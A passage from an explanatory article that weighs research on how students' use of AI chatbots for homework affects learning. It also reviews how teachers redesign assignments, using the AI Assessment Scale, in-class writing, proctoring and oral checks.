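The main doubt is whether something else went wrong at the same time as students took up AI. A student who loses interest in school might start using a chatbot and stop studying in the same month. Strömberg and colleagues answer that users' and non-users' scores moved together until the users started, and that drops of more than 20% in six months were extremely rare among students without AI. Such drops were extremely rare even in 2022 and 2023, when few students used AI and most of those who lost interest would have been in the comparison group. This answers the objection well, although the starting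 dates still depend on students' memories.

The size of the effect is harder to accept. A 20% fall was 1.4 standard deviations (SD), which would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averages across several subjects vary less than scores in one subject, which makes the effect look larger. Measured against the variation within a single subject, the effect is about 0.7 SD, still nearly four times the loss in Turkey.

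PISA scores, which have a standard deviation of about 100 points, give a rough check. If the 46% of students who used AI weekly to learn had each lost 0.7 SD, or about 70 points, the OECD's average science score would have fallen by about 32 points, but it didn't fall. This suggests that losses that large are not typical of weekly users everywhere. It doesn't refute the Chinese result, because PISA tests broader skills than a monthly exam and many students had probably used AI for less than two years.

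### Less time on word problems in the US

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effects of AI in records from ALEKS, an online math program. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points or lines on a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 31% among high school students, 27% among college students and 9% among middle schoolers, with no detectable change among fifth graders.

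The researchers then examined a college placement test that students take either at home or under supervision. Only those taking it at home sped up on word problems. If students had simply become better at math, the supervised group should have sped up too.

On questions that the software assigned at random in supervised tests, students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. The fall in the percentage correct is smaller. If students used to get 70% right, their odds were 70 to 30, or 2.33. Reducing that by a quarter gives 1.75, or about 64% right. The true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

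Nobody observed these students using AI. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no other explanation fits, because the odds of a correct answer rose by 85% in tests without supervision. But students' reading has also become weaker, which would hurt them more on word problems than on graphs. Weaker reading could explain part of the supervised decline, while AI use at home explains the better unsupervised scores. The study is strong evidence that students use AI to get through math problems and weaker evidence of how much they forget as a result. (Four of its five authors work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS.)

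### Trials in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes tested an ordinary chatbot and got a better result. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The researchers picked some students at random and allowed them to use AI, and about 70% of those students did. Everyone then took a test without AI, and nearly all returned about a week later for another test and essay, again without AI.

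Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 SD) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21 SD). Students in the AI group broke the rules more often on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this cheating may explain about a fifth of the first gain. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, but the later gain fell just short of statistical significance.

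A research assistant read the chat logs and sorted AI users by what they had asked for. The table shows how many standard deviations each group scored above or below students without AI.

| Use of ChatGPT | Share of users | First essay, with AI | First test | Essay a week later | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with it, mainly asking for explanations | 61% | +0.09 | +0.34 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
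| Did both | 27% | +0.89 | +0.58 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| Had it do the work | 9% | +1.50 | +0.29 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

The students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in by far the best first essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. That group probably had only six or seven members, so its exact scores are unreliable. Students also chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn. Even so, a drop in essay quality this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

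Other trials tested AI tools designed for teaching. According to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), Kestin and colleagues found that undergraduates learned more physics from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. Each student tried both methods, on different topics, so a difference in ability between groups is unlikely to explain the result. Students were tested immediately afterward, so the trial didn't show how long the advantage lasted.

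In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the math platform Eedi report a trial with 165 students at five UK secondary schools. An AI model drafted replies to students' questions, and human tutors checked each reply and could edit it before sending. These students later solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topics, compared with 60.7% for students taught by human tutors without AI. Human tutors are a demanding comparison, but a student using a chatbot at home has no teacher checking its replies. Google also has an interest in the result because it developed the model.

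In a trial closer to normal coursework, students with AI help did better on homework but not on the exam. In a college course on mathematical proofs, researchers gave a random half of 153 students early access to an AI chatbot and feedback on homework drafts. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that this half scored 2.56 points higher on homework, after adjusting for earlier homework. On the midterm, taken without AI, they averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

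### What the reviews add

Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.29. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. Many of the trials tested specially designed tutors, though, so the average doesn't predict what happens when students use any chatbot they like.

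*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covered only programming courses, found an average gain of 0.14 SD across ten studies. The interval ran from −0.18 to 0.47, so the average effect could be a modest loss or a fairly large gain. Results varied widely, perhaps partly because some studies let students keep using AI during the test.

Reviews that combine tests students took with AI and tests they took without it can greatly overstate learning. One review of 69 studies reported that ChatGPT and similar tools improved academic performance by 0.7 standard deviations, and *Distinguishing performance gains from learning* criticizes it for treating performance as learning. Another widely cited review, by Wang and Fan, reported a gain of 0.867. Its publisher, Springer Nature, retracted it on April 22, 2026, because of discrepancies in the analysis,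 according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. Critics had found that the review didn't weight the studies properly and overstated their effects, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026). The retraction removes one argument for AI in schools but isn't evidence that AI does harm.

### Who does the thinking

The clearest difference between helpful and harmful use is whether the student still has to work out the answer. A student who asks why a step in an equation is valid still has to use the explanation to finish the problem. If the chatbot gives the full solution, the student can hand it in without understanding it.

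Motivated students may be more likely to ask for explanations, so comparing users isn't enough. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly assigned students to different ways of using the same AI tool. In four, students did better on later tests when the researchers steered them toward doing more of the work themselves:

- the tutor version in Turkey, by 0.18 SD
- written guidance on using AI, by 0.22 SD
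- a structured series of prompts, by 0.78 SD
- a requirement to take notes, by 0.13 to 0.14 SD

The other two found no clear gain. In one, a tutor that guided students step by step did no better than ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, written advice made students paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores. Telling students how to use AI therefore seems to work sometimes, but a teacher can't assume that students will learn more just because they copy less.

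Spending less time on the work is a useful warning sign that a student is learning less. In China, the losses were concentrated among the students who finished fastest. At Middlebury, students who had ChatGPT do the work spent about a third less time reading and searching than those who used it for explanations. But saving time on a task like formatting a bibliography probably does little harm, unlike skipping the algebra that an assignment is meant to teach.

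### The case for harm and the case for help

The evidence that AI homework help harms learning starts with the Turkish experiment, where random assignment makes differences between students an unlikely explanation for the lower exam scores. The ALEKS and Chinese data suggest that many students use AI in the harmful way when unsupervised. The Chinese data also suggest that losses grow over months, so a trial lasting a few hours could miss most of them. Microsoft sells AI tools to schools, but its *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) also acknowledges that general chatbots can harm critical thinking when students use them without guidance.

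The most relevant evidence on the other side is the Middlebury trial, because its students used ordinary ChatGPT as they wished. They still seemed to remember more a week later. The average effect across 14 other experiments was also positive. Even in China, students who used AI but kept working for as long as before lost little. Only a quarter of the AI users in Common Sense Media's survey said they used AI's answers unchanged.

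The two sets of results differ partly because the students worked under different conditions. The Middlebury students knew they would be tested, could win prizes for correct answers and had little to gain from finishing early. A tenth grader at home can paste in the question and copy the answer, and may not face a test on the material for weeks. The evidence of harm is more relevant to unsupervised homework, though the size of the loss is very uncertain. The evidence of benefit applies better to study where students have a reason to learn the material and a teacher or a well-designed tool keeps them working. Both kinds of evidence could apply to the same student, who might use a chatbot to understand chemistry before a test and to avoid reading a novel.

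## How teachers are changing assignments

DeJager wants schools to keep homework and writing assignments, but to decide what each one should measure and set the rules on AI to match. DeJager recommends the AI Assessment Scale, which gives teachers five levels of AI use to choose from. Other teachers have changed where and how students do the work, so they rely less on students to follow the rules.

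### The five levels

Leon Furze, a former head of English, published the first version of the AI Assessment Scale on a blog in March 2023. Mike Perkins, Jasper Roe and Jason MacVaugh then adapted it with Furze for British University Vietnam. It used traffic-light colors, from red for no AI to green for full use. *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited* (Perkins, Roe and Furze, 2024) introduced the current version and dropped the colors because red looked like a ban and green like approval. The table combines that paper's explanations with the wording of the chart in Canterbury Christ Church University's *The AIAS 2024*.

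| Level | What a student may do |
|---|---|
| 1. No AI | Work under supervision, with no access to AI |
| 2. AI planning | Use AI for research, ideas and planning, then develop the ideas independently |
| 3. AI collaboration | Also use AI to draft and refine the work, but evaluate and change what it produces |
| 4. Full AI | Use AI for any part of the task, while directing it toward the assignment's goals |
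| 5. AI exploration | Work with the teacher on new uses of AI, such as a system that gives dancers feedback on their movements |

In the first version of the AI Assessment Scale, a teacher could assign level 1, which bans AI, to a take-home essay. Perkins and colleagues now reserve it for supervised work because they found that declaring an assignment AI-free no longer worked. Level 3 used to allow AI only for editing, and students had to attach their original text in an appendix. The current version drops this requirement because nobody can reliably check that the "original" is the student's own. Some schools still use the original 2023 chart, which Furze advises them to replace.

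### One paragraph at three levels

DeJager gives a paragraph on the theme of a short story as an example of homework that a chatbot can easily do. The story might be Shirley Jackson's "The Lottery," in which villagers draw lots every year and stone the loser to death.

At level 1, students read the story in class, put their devices away and spend 25 minutes writing a paragraph. The paragraph shows whether a student can find a theme and explain it without help, although slow writers may understand more than they have time to write. If the teacher announces the story a day early, some students may memorize a chatbot's answer, so it helps to withhold the exact question until class.

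At level 2, students may ask a chatbot at home for possible themes. They choose one theme, reject another, and bring notes to class explaining both decisions with evidence from the story. They then write the paragraph in class. This shows whether a student can judge an idea and support it, but not whether the student could have thought of it alone. If students write the paragraph at home too, the teacher can't tell whether they stopped using the chatbot after planning.

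At level 4, students have a chatbot write the paragraph, and then they explain what is accurate, incomplete or misleading in it. DeJager also suggests this task. A good critique shows that the student knows the story, but it is weak evidence that the student could have written the paragraph. Current chatbots are unlikely to get the plot of such a famous story wrong, so students may have to look for vague claims and missing evidence. A chatbot can also write the critique, so students would need to write it in class.

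### Labels that students can ignore

*Talk is cheap* (Corbin, Dawson and Liu, 2025) distinguishes two ways of changing an assignment. A "discursive" change, such as writing "No AI" at the top of a take-home essay, tells students how to approach the task, so it works only if they know the rule, understand it and choose to follow it. A "structural" change, such as having students write the essay in class, alters the task itself and doesn't depend on their cooperation. Carrigan (2026) quotes a passage in which Corbin and colleagues classify the AI Assessment Scale, traffic-light systems and forms on which students declare their AI use as discursive.

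When some students ignore a "No AI" label, those who obey it can end up worse off. If five students in a class of 25 hand in a chatbot's work, the teacher may not be able to tell which five, and will then grade the other 20 students' own work against the chatbot's.

Liu also helped develop the University of Sydney's "two-lane" approach, which has secure assessments to check what students can do and open ones in which they work with AI. It has no middle levels, because students can use AI however they like on any unsupervised task.

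Perkins and colleagues accept that teachers can't control AI use in unsupervised work, but reply that the scale is meant to help teachers and students talk about AI and to prompt teachers to redesign assessments. They also think five levels give students clearer guidance than two lanes. Furze (2025), in *How (not) to use the AIAS*, warns against just showing students the scale and asking them to stop at level 2, because "a sizeable number won't." Furze wants teachers to choose a level for each task and then change the instructions, the grading criteria and the evidence students hand in.

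This didn't satisfy Mark Bassett. In an essay reposted by Stephen's Lighthouse as *Blinded by the (traffic) lights* (2026), he accuses defenders of such scales of treating the "enforcement gap" as somebody else's problem. That is a little unfair to Furze, who had already accepted some of the blame for how schools misread the scale.

The critics are right about enforcement, though, and the reply mostly concedes the point. At home, levels 2 and 3 guide only the students who are willing to follow them. The levels still help a student whose six teachers each have different expectations, and a school that later has to show what it told a student, as Hingham did. Level 4 is easier to use at home because it forbids very little.

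Some schools have tried to make students more willing to cooperate. *Beyond Scales* (Furze, 2026) describes how Holland Hall, a K–12 school in Tulsa, Oklahoma, turned the scale into a dial and gave students the reason for each setting. The school's student guide, *AI Friction* (Beckwith, 2025), also lists warning signs, such as letting AI dictate a whole plan. Saskatoon Public Schools in Canada removed the numbers so that the levels would look like options rather than steps on a ladder. Staff there found that conversations with students moved beyond whether they could use AI. Furze gives no figures from either place on whether students followed the rules more often or learned more.

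### The pilot in Vietnam

British University Vietnam, a private university with about 2,500 students, banned AI in written work in January 2023 and introduced the first version of the AI Assessment Scale that October. *The AI Assessment Scale (AIAS) in action* (Furze, Perkins and colleagues, 2024) counted the misconduct cases involving AI before and after the change.

| Semester starting | Assignments submitted | AI misconduct cases | Cases per 1,000 assignments |
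|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1,722 | 112 | 65 |
| April 2023 | 5,255 | 86 | 16 |
| July 2023 | 1,576 | 4 | 2.5 |
| October 2023 (scale introduced) | 3,996 | 0 | 0 |
| January 2024 | 4,159 | 4 | 1 |

Furze and colleagues credit the scale with reducing misconduct, but the misconduct rate had fallen by 96% before students started using the scale. They think the earlier fall came from students' growing awareness of the penalties.

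The university also changed what it counted as misconduct. Level 3 became the standard for take-home work, so students could use AI to edit their writing. If a student used AI for more than that, the teacher could lower the grade without reporting a case. The number of cases could therefore have fallen to zero even if students kept using AI exactly as before.

In the pilot, average grades were 5.9% higher than in the same semester a year earlier, and pass rates rose by a third. Students who had struggled to write in English may have shown more of what they knew. But the Turkish experiment found that students with AI can also hand in better work without learning more. The pilot had no control group, and Furze and colleagues, who created the scale, acknowledge that attributing all the gains to it would be speculative. The pilot also used an older version of the scale at a university, so it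 is weak evidence of what would happen in a tenth grade classroom.

### Writing in class and on paper

Casey Cuny, who has taught English for 23 years, told Fortune (2025), "Anything you send home, you have to assume is being AI'ed." Judging by Common Sense Media's survey, most students don't hand in AI's answers unchanged, but a teacher who can't tell which students do may still have everyone write in class.

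A national poll suggests that many teachers have changed their assignments because of AI. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) polled 545 K–12 teachers from a randomly recruited panel between April 27 and May 5, with a margin of error of 5 points. About four in ten teachers said AI had led them to require more work by hand, and about four in ten required more work in class, according to Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet*. The two groups probably overlap, so between about 40% and 80% of teachers had made at least one of these changes.

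The poll doesn't show how much work each teacher moved. A teacher who added one handwritten quiz counts the same as one who put a whole course on paper. The sample also includes elementary school teachers, many of whose students already did most of their work by hand in class, so the share may well be higher among high school teachers.

K-12 Dive reports that 59% of the teachers said AI was weakening trust between them and their students, and 57% said it made it harder to assess what students know. About half of DeJager's respondents had a similar concern about assessment. The surveys' wording differs, but the Ipsos sample is much better, so it supports DeJager's main argument more firmly than his own survey does.

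Michele Naber, who teaches biology at El Toro High School in California, now has students do all lab work in class and counts homework far less toward their grades. Naber used to give extra credit for beach cleanups if students brought a photo as proof, but stopped after Naber's son showed how easily AI could fake a picture of the registration table.

Some teachers can't make these changes. Josh Kauffman teaches seventh grade English at a virtual public school in Alabama, where students don't come to a classroom. Kauffman tries to persuade them that teachers value students' own writing, even with typos, more than AI-generated text. This is a discursive approach in Corbin and colleagues' sense. Kauffman has seen a substantial rise in AI-generated assignments.

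Moving work into a classroom also does little to prevent cheating if nobody is watching. Princeton University had held in-class exams without supervision since 1893, relying on students to sign a pledge and report cheating. In *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations*, a proposal to end this practice, Jarrett and Gordin (2026) explain that students can now get answers from AI on a small device that their classmates may not notice. Students had also become reluctant to report each other openly because they feared public shaming on social media. The lack of supervision had become a bigger problem in recent years because the university had replaced many take-home exams with in-class ones.

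Princeton's faculty voted on May 11, 2026, with one vote against, to require instructors to supervise in-class exams, according to *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026). The rule took effect on July 1. Instructors act as witnesses and report suspected cheating to the student-run Honor Committee, which still decides the cases. In a survey of 806 students before the vote, 50.1% favored supervision and 44.9% opposed it. The proposal relied on students' and teachers' perception that cheating was widespread and didn't estimate how common it was. In September, *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (The Daily Princetonian, 2026) added some evidence that cheating was growing, though cases can also rise because people report more of them.

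### Oral explanations and records of drafts

A teacher can keep assigning take-home writing and ask students to explain it afterward. For a paragraph on "The Lottery," the teacher could ask, "Why does nobody in the village refuse to take part?" A good answer is evidence that the student understands the story, even if a chatbot helped with the paragraph. It doesn't show who wrote the sentences, so this approach suits assignments about reading better than ones about writing.

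The main drawback of asking students to explain their work is the time it takes. A high school teacher with five classes of 25 students would need more than ten hours to talk to each student for five minutes. Questioning five randomly chosen students per class for three minutes each would take 15 minutes of class time. Each student would have a one-in-five chance of having to explain any given assignment. A student who copied ten assignments would have an 89% chance of having to explain at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰), which might be enough to deter copying.

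Ashley Kannan, who teaches eighth grade history in Oak Park, Illinois, has built one-on-one conferences into a writing assignment. *The End of Homework* (Toppo, 2026), an article for the education news site The 74, reports that Kannan's students still write a paragraph that identifies a historical figure and puts that person in context. They now develop it in the conferences, where Kannan can hear what a student thinks before reading the finished paragraph.

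Other teachers collect evidence of how students write. The director of the University of Baltimore's writing program recommended Brisk, an app that tracks students' activity as they write, according to *These teachers fight AI cheating with classes that force students to show* (Tiku, 2026). Such records can help in a dispute, as they did in Hingham, but they don't prove who wrote the text.

Jason Gulya, an English professor at Berkeley College in the US, has students divide their writing process into steps, give each step a level on the AI Assessment Scale and defend that choice. But he warns that teachers never see the process itself, only more products of it. A teacher who collects notes, an outline and three drafts has more to grade, and a chatbot can write all of them. Students may also feel that the teacher is constantly watching them.

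The Laguna Beach school district in California asks students to disclose their AI use through an add-on for Google Docs. The district's surveys suggest that students mostly do so honestly, but surveys are a weak check on honesty. Sina Rismanchian told Toppo that in earlier research with 70 undergraduates, more than half of those whom researchers had watched relying on AI denied using it. Students are probably more honest when they have nothing to lose by disclosing, so a district that wants honest answers shouldn't use them to punish students.

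### Whether to keep homework

The teachers Toppo interviewed have responded to AI in different ways. Al Rabanera teaches math at La Vista High School in Fullerton, California, to students who are short of credits for graduation. Rabanera has stopped sending home problems that students can paste into a chatbot. Instead, students make posters, do design challenges in class and work through a unit on buying a car, which covers interest rates and monthly payments. For practice, they often write their own word problems about their interests.

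A chatbot can also write a word problem about a student's favorite sport. Personal assignments may still help if they make students care more about the work. Justin Reich of MIT, who has spent years studying why students cheat, finds that they often say they do it because an assignment doesn't seem worth their time. Others say they ran out of time, felt pressure to do well or got stuck with nobody to help. Making an assignment more interesting does little for a student who is stuck.

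Denise Pope of Stanford University recommends starting homework in class. In the first ten minutes, the teacher can see who has finished and who doesn't understand the question, and can help the confused students before they go home. Pope also wants teachers to review all the homework they assign and ask whether each assignment makes students do the thinking it should.

Pope thinks people exaggerate how much AI has changed homework, because students copied from each other long before ChatGPT. Challenge Success, the school reform project she co-founded, surveyed nearly 30,000 high school students. In the past month, 32.7% said they had copied someone else's homework and 32.8% said they had used AI when they weren't allowed to. The second figure is a much better measure of cheating than the College Board's 84%, although Toppo doesn't explain how the project chose the students, and some students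 may not have admitted cheating.

AI may have given students a second way to avoid the work rather than replacing copying. Pope concludes that students are swapping one shortcut for another, but the two percentages alone don't show this. If students were swapping, copying should have become less common, and Pope says it remains as common as ever.

Giving homework less weight in the grade, as Naber does, reduces the reward for cheating. If homework counts for 20% of the grade, a student who copies and scores 100 instead of 60 gains 8 points overall. If it counts for 5%, the same student gains only 2 points. But honest students also get less credit for their effort, and some may stop doing the work. Whether ungraded homework leads to more learning depends on how many students keep practicing without a grade, and none of the teachers in Toppo's article had measured that.

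Ending homework would stop students from copying it, but they would also lose the practice. Reich admits that some assignments are "dumb or don't work," but thinks that some of the many hours students spend on homework must be useful, and that without them "there's just going to be less learning." The evidence from China supports keeping homework for students who do the work themselves, but gives less reason to keep assigning problems that most of a class will paste into a chatbot.

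Tom Loveless, a researcher who has studied homework, says teachers have been assigning less of it for at least a decade. He thinks AI could speed up that decline if teachers stop trusting take-home work. AI could also reverse the decline if teachers come to believe that students have a capable helper at home.

### Time, disability and long writing

Writing in class takes time from teaching. If a class meets 180 times a year and each essay needs three periods for planning, writing and revising, six essays take up a tenth of the year. That time isn't entirely lost, because the teacher learns things from watching students write that a finished essay wouldn't show, such as who can't get started.

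Students who freeze when speaking or writing under time pressure may seem to know less than they do. A short, ungraded conversation should be less frightening than a formal oral exam. Take-home work also causes anxiety, because many students fear being falsely accused of using AI. Students who write in front of the teacher have less reason to worry about that.

Handwritten tests and device bans can be harder on students with disabilities. A handwritten test may measure how well a student controls a pen, and a ban on all devices can take away tools a student needs to take part. Perkins and colleagues suggest giving such students a scribe or a simple writing tablet with a keyboard. In *Beyond Scales*, a companion to the essay of the same title on how schools adapted the scale, Furze warns that students allowed to use technology may then be accused of gaming the system. AI itself also helps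 some students. Ellie Rodriguez, a special education teacher in Florida, praised a student on the autism spectrum for using AI to get through an assignment the student could not otherwise have done.

Supervision may also become harder. Furze cites work by Corbin, Sharpe and Dawson on AI glasses and other wearable devices, which could let a student get help without a teacher noticing. In a talk that Furze discusses, Australian education researcher Jason Lodge points out that, for now, a teacher who sees 25 students several times a week has an advantage over a university lecturer with 300. Furze worries that schools will copy universities' security measures anyway and use AI as an excuse for more high-stakes exams.

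Long writing assignments are the hardest to replace. Students can write a paragraph in one lesson, but not a research paper that requires them to read several books, change their minds and rewrite the argument. John Singleton, an economist at the University of Rochester, calls it "insane" to assign short take-home essays to college students now, but also regrets losing writing as a way to see how they think. A high school teacher could keep the research paper as homework, then have students spend one class period writing a page from memory on its main argument and the best objection to it. Students who turned in a chatbot's paper might still do well if they had studied it carefully, but they would have had to learn the argument.
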